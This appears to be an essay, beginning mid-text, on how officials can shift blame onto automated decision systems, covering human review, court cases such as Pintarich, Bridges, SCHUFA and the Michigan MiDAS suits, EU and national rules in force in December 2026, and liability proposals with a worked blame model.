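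The argument that people cannot oversee algorithms is probably too broad. In the Wisconsin bail experiment, judges made better decisions than they would have by automatically following the algorithm's recommendation. The political argument is harder to answer because it holds even where reviewers improve some decisions. A caseworker who can explain why they accepted a refusal usually cannot explain why the department bought the model.

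### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation and its designers.

One of her cases began in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Volvo's built-in emergency braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it did not operate while Uber's software was driving.

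Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that almost never needed help and then react within seconds, which people are known to do badly. The investigators also criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that such a job produces.

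Safety rules can make it more likely that the human reviewer takes the blame. Elish points out that regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have failed. A department that counts its software as safe because a caseworker checks the results puts the caseworker in the same position.

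Elish expects this to happen mainly just after a sudden, well-publicised accident. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but the story reached the public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her idea therefore fits a wrongful arrest better than it fits Robodebt, whose errors came to light gradually and which had removed most of the officials who could have taken the blame.

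*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments on where people place blame in such a system. In them, 780 people read about an AI triage tool that wrongly gave low priority to a hospital patient, who then died. They rated the responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

It made little difference whether the nurse had to approve every decision or only stepped in when necessary. Ratings of the nurse changed greatly only when the system ran without human oversight. In the second experiment, some participants read that the system was badly designed. This shifted blame slightly towards the IT staff and the board, but people held the nurse just as responsible as when the design was good.

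### The button nobody can press in time

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control, even when there was no time to do so.

*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. The half who learned that the car also had a manual mode, which its owner had chosen not to use, condemned the owner more than the other half did. Participants still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so if the car had a manual mode. The researchers found the same pattern with a surgical robot, software that reads X-rays and a program that invests money.

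In a survey of 97 Americans, most preferred a self-driving car with a manual override, even though it cost 10 per cent more and the car drove better by itself.

These results may tempt a government department to add an override, because doing so moves some blame from the organisation to its staff, whether or not they can use it. This may matter in Australia, where a Senate committee wants aged-care assessors to regain the power to override their tool. If the government restored that power but kept the same workloads, assessors could take more of the blame for results they had no time to question. However, the car's owner had chosen to buy it, and people may be more forgiving of a caseworker who had no say in the software. Nyilasy and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since the bank employees in their stories took extra blame for an AI teammate they hadn't chosen.

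### When an agent works between reviews

A caseworker who reviews a risk score has one result to check, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at its work. To process a claim for help with rent, it might search payroll records, decide which months are typical, discard a payslip it cannot read and draft a refusal. If it takes 40 steps and has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each, the chance of at least one mistake is about 33 per cent. The caseworker sees a well-written letter that does not mention the discarded payslip.

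In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that reviewing final outputs comes too late for such systems, because people make the important choices earlier, when they decide which goals the system should pursue and how it should weigh them. He imagines a city whose software balances cost, environmental targets and performance. Over time the software directs investment to neighbourhoods that are already doing well, although no single decision looks wrong to the official who approves it.

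He wants governments to set limits before a system goes into use, covering what it may optimise, which data it may use, when it must stop and ask a person, and when it must shut down. Vendors would have to show that their products stay within these limits before winning a contract.

This is sensible, but the evidence for the problem is still thin. The city is hypothetical, and one of Santoro's real examples, a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produces a risk score for staff to consider. Limits set in advance cannot cover every unusual case, and handling those cases was the main reason for having a reviewer. An agent could instead pause before any step that is hard to undo, such as rejecting a document or stopping a payment, and show the official the evidence for that step alone.

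### What real review requires

A reviewer needs time to examine the case, information beyond the machine's answer, authority to overrule it and confidence that doing so will bring no penalty. Outsiders can check for each of these, and several of the systems already described lacked at least one:

| Condition | How to check it | Where it was missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Compare the minutes allowed for each file with how long a full check takes | Kentucky judges decided bail in a telephone call of a few minutes |
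| Information | Ask whether reviewers see the original evidence and the reasons for the result | Dutch officials received no explanation of a high risk score |
| Authority | Look for cases in which a reviewer changed the result | Australian assessors cannot change the result for ongoing home support |
| No penalty | Compare how managers treat staff who override often and staff who rarely do | The Australian department said it would monitor overrides of other results when managing contracts |

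Enough time for review may be the condition that departments are least willing to meet, because the savings from automation come largely from spending less time on each case. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

Under the last condition, reviewers may still have to justify an override. But if only those who disagree with the machine must give a reason, agreeing is quicker and safer. Albright found that a recommendation changed Kentucky judges' decisions even though the risk scores stayed the same, which suggests how much this imbalance could matter. A department could ask for a short reason either way, or have officials record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people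 think first in this way reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice, though they disliked it.

Neither meeting all four conditions nor counting overrides would prove that review works. If reviewers change 1 per cent of results, the system may be wrong 1 per cent of the time, or it may be wrong 10 per cent of the time while reviewers miss most of the errors. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into their X-ray images and recording how many they spot. A benefits department could likewise add 100 files with known errors to its caseworkers' queues without telling them, and record how many they catch.

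Green would require this kind of evidence before a system goes into use. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. If caseworkers caught only 15 of the 100 planted errors, the agency's head would have to explain why the agency wanted to rely on their review.

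## Public law: who may decide and what must be explained

An agency that never tests its human reviewers may still have to defend its decisions in court. Long before governments used computers, judges limited how far officials could hand over their powers. They now apply those limits to automated decision systems, and legislatures have added new ones. The question here is whether each rule makes it harder for an official to say that the machine decided.

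### The older rules

An official may use a legal power only if the law gives it to that official or allows someone else to use it on their behalf. In 1970 an English court applied this rule to a planning appeal by a company called Lavender, which wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide the appeal, but he dismissed it because his policy was to refuse such appeals whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A caseworker who refuses every claim that a model flags is in a similar position to the housing minister.

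An official with discretion must also be willing to use it. In a House of Lords case of the same period, the government had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received no grant. The Lords allowed the rule because officials handling many applications may need one, but required them to listen to anyone with something new to say. An automated system could meet this requirement if staff can make real exceptions to its results, but would probably fail if they had no way to consider a fact that the form left out.

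Governments must usually give people notice and a chance to respond before taking something away from them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped a person's welfare payments. Duties to give reasons vary more. English and Australian judges have not recognised a general duty, though many statutes require reasons, while South Africa's constitution guarantees written reasons to anyone whose rights an official decision has harmed. In *The ghost in the bureaucracy*, Moloto (2026) argues that African governments cannot use software to escape such constitutional duties. Moloto also claims that politicians "routinely blame the software", which goes beyond the evidence. The ministers responsible for Robodebt, for example, defended their system.

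Legislation can override the first two rules, as it has for home support in Australian aged care. A delegate who tells John Wilson's family that the law left no choice is telling the truth, and the family's complaint is really against whoever made the rules.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

Officials can also deny that they decided anything. The leading Australian case is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer typed details into a template, and the software produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was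 a mistake and he still owed most of the interest.

Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They accepted that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward sign of that conclusion, and that the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that officials could then disown letters they had sent out in the form of decisions. He thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines do more of the deciding. Campbell (2018) reported in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear an appeal.

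This ruling makes it easier for an official to blame the machine. The tax office was not bound by its own letter because software had supplied the wording and no person had thought about it. The same reasoning could hurt someone refused by a fully automated system, because a court might find that there was no decision to review.

Parliament can prevent this by passing a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of Australian federal legislation that authorise automated decisions, including a social security provision from 2001. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, says in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that new laws of this kind must identify, by position, the person with ultimate responsibility for the decision, usually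 the minister or a senior official such as the department's head.

An official in that position cannot tell a court that nobody made the decision, and Parliament knows whom to question. But the official may be responsible for a million decisions without having seen any of them, and can still tell the public that the software went wrong.

### Secret formulas in court

Other cases concern officials who cannot explain a result because a company keeps its method secret. South Wales Police used live facial recognition, a trained model that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The cameras probably scanned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, while he was shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had acted unlawfully, for three reasons:

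- The rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- The force's assessment of the risks to privacy was inadequate.
- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

In *Bridges*, the manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but held that the police could not delegate their equality duty to the company. The force also pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone was stopped. The court did not think that was enough, because people make mistakes too. The ruling therefore makes it much harder for a public body to avoid responsibility by pointing to its vendor or its human reviewer. The court did not ban the technology, and the force later resumed using it under revised policies.

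Two American courts reached similar conclusions about simpler systems. Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it wanted to dismiss those with low scores. The vendor, SAS, kept the calculations secret, and the district did not check them. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were correct. The judge wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but if the district could not offer a fair process without revealing them, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

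Idaho used a statistical formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many were told that their budgets would fall, but not why. Officials at first refused to release the formula, calling it a trade secret. It was a spreadsheet, and its designers had discarded about two thirds of their initial records because of errors and gaps. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process, and the state had to replace it.

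Wisconsin's Supreme Court was more permissive in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the case about the COMPAS risk score. It held that judges may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the score must include a warning to judges that the developer keeps its method secret and that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias.

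These American rulings can be reconciled. Houston's teachers could lose their jobs mainly because of a score, whereas the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis also had Loomis's criminal record and the facts of his crimes. A court is more likely to demand an explanation of a score when officials depend on it heavily. But this gives officials a reason to play down their dependence. After *Loomis*, a judge cannot say in court that the score decided the sentence, even if it did, and can nearly always find a few other reasons to give.

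In 2020 a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud whose indicators the government had kept secret. Mark and Morison (2025) note in *Governing AI Decision-Making* that the court criticised the system's excessive opacity.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A benefits office will usually need such a law, because an applicant who depends on the money can hardly consent freely.

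The word "solely" seemed to allow two defences. A company that calculated scores could say that its customers made the decisions, and a customer could say that an employee had approved each one. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the first defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

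The German court that referred the case pointed out that SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it, because SCHUFA had not told the lender how the score worked.

The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to the National Law Review, it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

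The ruling concerned a private lender, but governments also buy scores from vendors. That same month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling's reasoning to a statistical score that the state employment service used to sort job seekers. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how much the service's counsellors relied on the score.

The SCHUFA judgment matters for blame avoidance because officials have opposite incentives in politics and in court. A minister may want to tell angry voters that the machine decided, while the minister's lawyers will want to argue that it only advised, so that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Under SCHUFA, whether Article 22 applies depends less on how officials describe the system's role than on how they use its score.

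It may be hard to establish what caseworkers do with a score, and the court set no numerical threshold. Suppose a benefits office refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its caseworkers may be deferring to the score, or the score may be accurate. The office could find out by giving the same files to other caseworkers without the scores. If they refused about 950, the score would be changing few decisions. If they refused 600, the score would account for more than a third of the refusals. An office that wanted to avoid Article 22 could instead tell staff to overturn a few results, which would lower the refusal rate without making them consider cases more carefully.

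The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is about what the person can then find out. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, said it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and that the rest was a trade secret. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of other people's scores to compare with hers.

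The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit was assessed automatically could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by datenschutz notizen. The explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision, so a complicated formula alone is not enough, according to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company claiming a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

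A department in the European Union that buys a score can therefore no longer answer every question by citing the vendor's secrets. The department would be wise to secure the right to an explanation before signing the contract. However, the ruling entitles people only to an account of how the system treated their data, not of why the department chose to use the system.

### What is in force in December 2026

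Many of the systems that have caused the most harm were simple formulas, and some of the newer rules do not cover them:

| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 | Does it cover a simple formula? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Yes, if it uses personal data |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses such as benefits and policing | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Mostly not |
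| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Provisions on automated decisions in force since February 2026 | Yes, if it uses personal data |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force since 2019, revised in 2025 | Yes |
| US federal memorandum on agencies' use of AI | In force since April 2025 | Mostly not |
| Australian duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies | Starts on 10 December 2026 | Yes |
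| Australian framework for automated decisions | Still in development | Not settled |

Under the AI Act, public bodies that use high-risk AI will have to assess its effects on people's rights, assign trained staff to oversee it and tell people when AI is used to make decisions about them. People will also be able to ask what part the AI played. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date for this group of uses as 2 December 2027. The postponed duties cover education, law enforcement and border management, among other areas, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. A few bans, such as the one on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

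Once the duties apply, officials will have to assess a system in advance, so they will find it harder to say they did not know what it might do. But the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. An agency could probably run another scheme like Robodebt without breaching the Act, though Article 22 would still apply to such a scheme in the European Union.

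Under Britain's 2025 Act, organisations no longer have to fit one of Article 22's three exceptions to automate most significant decisions. Tighter limits remain mainly for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about the decision, let them contest it and provide human intervention if asked. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a department cannot avoid these duties by having a caseworker click through a list of refusals. Central government departments must also publish records of their algorithms, but Mark and Morison found only a small collection of records with fairly basic information. They see a wider shift since 2024 towards softer rules that favour innovation.

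Canada's directive does the most to identify who is responsible. Before a federal department uses a system to make or assist an administrative decision, a senior official must complete an assessment that rates the system's impact on a four-level scale. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The head of the department must approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve one at the fourth. A minister would find it awkward to blame a system that fellow ministers had approved. Departments must also give notice and explain their decisions. Because the directive is government policy rather than a statute, someone harmed by a breach has to rely mainly on ordinary administrative law.

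The American memorandum has the same weakness, because the White House can replace it at any time. It requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its effects, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a written waiver, which at least records who accepted the risk.

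State disclosure laws vary in strength. Connecticut requires its agencies to list their AI systems and assess them for discrimination, and Texas requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A 2019 Idaho law addresses secrecy more directly by opening the records behind pretrial risk scores to public inspection and stopping vendors from using trade secrets to withhold information from defendants. Defendants can use these records to show what an official should have known, while a list of systems does little to stop an official from blaming one of them.

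Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, more than three years after the Robodebt royal commission recommended considering one. In July 2026 the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* listed a framework for federal agencies among ministers' plans. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026), it would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that staff would have to be able to override high-risk systems and that agencies generally could not automate discretionary judgements. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

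The duty that starts on 10 December is much narrower. Agencies and many companies will have to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* warns that the duty may apply even when a person makes the final decision. Agencies will therefore find it harder to hide their use of software, but no harder to blame the software for a decision. A family like John Wilson's could learn from the policy that a computer helps to rank applicants, but not why it gave him a low priority.

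## Liability: who pays and who is punished

When a court finds a public decision unlawful, it usually cancels the decision and tells the agency to decide again. This does not compensate someone who lost her flat while she waited. To get money she normally has to bring a separate claim, and she faces several obstacles:

- State immunity: by an old doctrine, people can sue a government only with its consent. Many countries have relaxed this, but people still cannot ordinarily sue an American state for damages in federal court.
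- Officials' immunity: American officials have "qualified immunity" from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established.
- Fault and causation: she usually has to prove that someone was careless, or worse, and that this caused her loss. In England, the fact that a decision was unlawful is not enough.
- The vendor: she has no contract with the company that supplied the software. The company's contract with the agency may limit what it has to pay, and it may say that the evidence she needs is a trade secret.

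Two lawsuits over MiDAS, the rule-based system that falsely accused unemployed people in Michigan of fraud, tested most of these obstacles.

### Suing the state

Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. In September it accepted that he had been eligible all along, and later returned his money.

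Bauserman and others sued the agency in Michigan state court for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. They spent years arguing about whether they had sued in time. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that the six-month limit ran from the day the agency first took a claimant's property. Under that rule, one of the three named claimants had still sued too late.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices ruled that people could claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution. This does not apply if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The agency argued that ordinary benefit appeals were adequate, but the court found that they did not remedy the taking of property without a fair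 hearing.

The court also held the state liable for what its agents do, whether or not they are following official policy. Claimants therefore did not have to identify the official at fault, which largely removes the problem of many hands. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* notes that the court separately ruled out governmental immunity as a defence to such claims.

Justice David Viviano, dissenting, argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages, although courts can order an agency to stop violating the constitution. Such an order would have done little for people whose money the agency had already taken. But Viviano's view is close to the federal position. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains that the US Supreme Court had just made it almost impossible to claim damages directly under the federal Constitution unless Congress has authorised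 the claim.

Michigan settled for $20 million, which the legislature had to appropriate, according to MIRS News' *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people shared the money. That averages $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) had reported about 40,000 affected workers.

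Taxpayers paid for the settlement over the state's violation of people's rights. In the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the agency's director, Julia Dale, said the lawsuit had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system". Dale took over long after the false accusations and had little need to protect herself, but she still described the failure as a technical one.

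### Suing the vendors and officials

Patti Jo Cahoo and others went to federal court, where they could not seek damages from the state itself. They instead sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees under a federal law that allows lawsuits against people who violate constitutional rights while exercising state power.

FAST Enterprises, the contractor that built MiDAS, argued that MiDAS was not a "person" anyone could sue. The Sixth Circuit had already rejected a similar argument from agency officials on appeal in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), because "MiDAS did not create itself". In the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan gave FAST the same answer and accused it of "deflecting blame" onto the computer.

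FAST and CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that managed the project, also argued that the agency had made the decisions. The judge instead considered whether they could have foreseen what the agency would do. CSG had recommended spreading earnings evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable information. It had also advised the agency to emphasise that staff could find fraud even if a claimant did not reply. But CSG had suggested a clearer questionnaire as well, and the agency ignored that advice.

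The judge compared CSG to a probation department that had recommended a treatment programme with religious content. A court had held that the department could be liable for violating the offender's rights even though a judge imposed the programme, because judges naturally follow such recommendations. Claimants could use the same reasoning against a vendor whose software recommends refusals to busy caseworkers.

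FAST's better argument was that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The judge replied that Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims. FAST had also promised in its contract that the system would comply with the law. This helped the claimants, although the contract was meant to protect the agency. But the judge decided only that the claims could go ahead, not that either vendor was liable. Both claims were still pending in June 2023.

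Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's former director, and Stephen Geskey, who had headed its policy unit, also remained in the case. Moffett-Massey's name appeared under "authorized by" on the fraud questionnaires and notices, but most of MiDAS was already in place when she became director in April 2014. Geskey testified that he had advised against the rules that produced fraud findings. The record did not show whether he had given that advice to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both.

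The dispute never reached a jury. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) gave both officials qualified immunity by two votes to one. By then the trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and none of the four remaining claimants had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had instead sought repayment of past benefits, months or years after sending the claimants notices that they had 30 days to challenge. The majority found no earlier case that clearly made this procedure unconstitutional.

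The majority agreed that it made no sense to let a computer decide whether someone had meant to commit fraud. But it said it would have ruled the same way if employees had done the work: "Technology has nothing to do with it". Judge Alice Batchelder, dissenting, wrote that the two officials "appear to argue their incompetence as an excuse" and would have let a jury decide.

Courts rejected the defense that the computer was to blame, but they accepted qualified immunity. Supporters of the immunity say that officials would be too timid if they risked personal ruin over unsettled law. This is reasonable, but the immunity tends to protect officials most when they try something untested, because new procedures are the least likely to have a precedent against them.

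### What European product law leaves out

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date by a day.

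The directive removes some of the obstacles that claimants faced in Michigan. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence while protecting its trade secrets, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. A manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, so it cannot defend itself with Matthias's argument that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do.

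But the directive allows compensation for only certain kinds of harm. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A patient could therefore claim if faulty software led a public hospital to miss a stroke. Financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not count on their own, so a tenant could not claim for being wrongly refused housing benefit.

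Someone who became ill after a false accusation of fraud might try to claim, but would have to show that the software was unsafe, not just inaccurate. The claim would also normally be against the manufacturer, not the department that chose the software or set its rules. The General Data Protection Regulation may help more, because it allows compensation for financial loss and distress, and a public body that has broken the regulation is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm.

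The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that depend on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts presume causation under certain conditions and order AI providers to hand over evidence. The proposal might have helped people with purely financial losses where national law allowed such claims.

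The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to drop its proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025. The directive would have done little for victims of simple formulas such as Robodebt's, because it used the AI Act's definition of AI.

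### Proposals for assigning responsibility

Under strict liability, an agency would pay for every wrongful decision its AI system produced, even if nobody had been careless. Victims would not have to investigate the software, and the agency would gain nothing by staying ignorant of the system's errors. When liability depends on fault, an agency has a reason not to test its system for errors, because the results can become the best evidence against it. The main objection to strict liability is that taxpayers pay, while the official who chose the system may have left. The law would also have to define a wrongful decision, which is fairly easy for an unpaid benefit but very hard for bail.

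Making a named senior official responsible for each system would give a parliament or regulator someone to question and, if necessary, discipline. British banks have had a similar arrangement since 2016, under which regulators can punish a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area. But a named official can become a scapegoat, as the case of Moffett-Massey, who signed forms she had inherited, suggests. The official should therefore have the power to stop the system, and each successor should have to review it before taking responsibility for it.

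Reversing the burden of proof would require the agency to show that its system worked properly or did not cause the loss. This is attractive because the agency has the records, while the applicant may have only a letter. However, an agency with incomplete records might have to pay for losses it did not cause. The product liability directive is a compromise, since it helps claimants mainly when the defendant withholds evidence or the technology makes proof too difficult.

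In a vendor indemnity, the vendor promises to reimburse the agency for what it has to pay victims. The vendor can often fix a fault more cheaply than anyone else, and a vendor with an unreliable product would have to charge more. But small vendors may be unable to pay, and a vendor should not have to cover harm caused by a policy that the agency insisted on. An agency with a complete indemnity also has less reason to check what it is buying.

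Britain is considering a duty of candour under the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. Police covered up their mistakes and blamed the supporters. Lawless (2026) reported in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026. It then needed approval from the House of Lords, and PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) still described it as a bill on 29 October.

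The Hillsborough Law would require officials to be open with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, and would make it a crime to fail to do so or to mislead the public, according to Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons* (2026). Robodebt is a good argument for such a duty, because officials misled the Ombudsman in 2017 and the scheme continued for more than two years. But the threat of prosecution might also make officials write less down and consult a lawyer before they speak. Officials also cannot reveal what they do not know. Craig Guildford, for example, seems to have believed what he said when he wrongly told MPs that his police force did not use AI.

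### Making the AI itself liable

Some people have suggested making AI systems legal persons. Companies already have this status, which lets them own money and pay damages even though they cannot feel guilt. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider something similar for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea. The best argument for it is that an AI system with its own insurance could compensate a victim without anyone having to prove which programmer or official was careless.

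Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. This objection is strong for public decisions. A liable model could pay only with money that people had given it, and once that ran out, those who chose it or profited from it could say that the liable party had already paid. Compulsory insurance could compensate victims just as quickly while leaving the agency and vendor responsible. Some people support AI personhood because AI systems might have interests of their own, but that has little to do with who should pay for a wrongful refusal.

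### Which rules change an official's choice

Compensating people for wrongful decisions can fail to deter the officials responsible, and an invented example shows why. The head of a benefits department can have caseworkers decide claims or let a model do it. Caseworkers would wrongly refuse 100 people a year, and the model 150. Each wrongful refusal brings the head 0.10 units of blame if a caseworker made it, but only 0.04 if the model did, because people also blame the vendor and the software. The head would therefore receive 10 units of blame a year with caseworkers and 6 with the model, even though the model wrongly refuses more people.

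The head's burden is *N* × (*b* + *c*), where *N* is the number of wrongful refusals, *b* is the blame for each, and *c* is the average cost of each to the department's budget. Without liability, *c* is zero, and the burden is 10 units with caseworkers and 6 with the model. Choosing the model therefore reduces the head's burden by 4 units, even though it harms more people.

Suppose that each successful claim against the department costs its budget 0.20 units. A quarter of victims succeed if they must prove fault, half succeed if the burden of proof is reversed, and all succeed under strict liability:

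| Rule | Burden with caseworkers | Burden with model | Gain from choosing the model | Victims compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 10 | 6 | 4 | None |
| Strict liability, central treasury pays | 10 | 6 | 4 | All |
| Strict liability, department pays | 30 | 36 | −6 | All |
| Strict liability, department pays, vendor repays it for the model's mistakes | 30 | 6 | 24 | All |
| Victim must prove fault, department pays | 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 | A quarter |
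| Reversed burden of proof, department pays | 20 | 21 | −1 | Half |
| Named official takes the same blame (0.10) either way | 10 | 15 | −5 | None |
| Duty of candour raises blame for the model's mistakes to 0.07 | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 | None |
| AI is a legal person, and blame for its mistakes falls to 0.02 | 10 | 3 | 7 | Until its money runs out |

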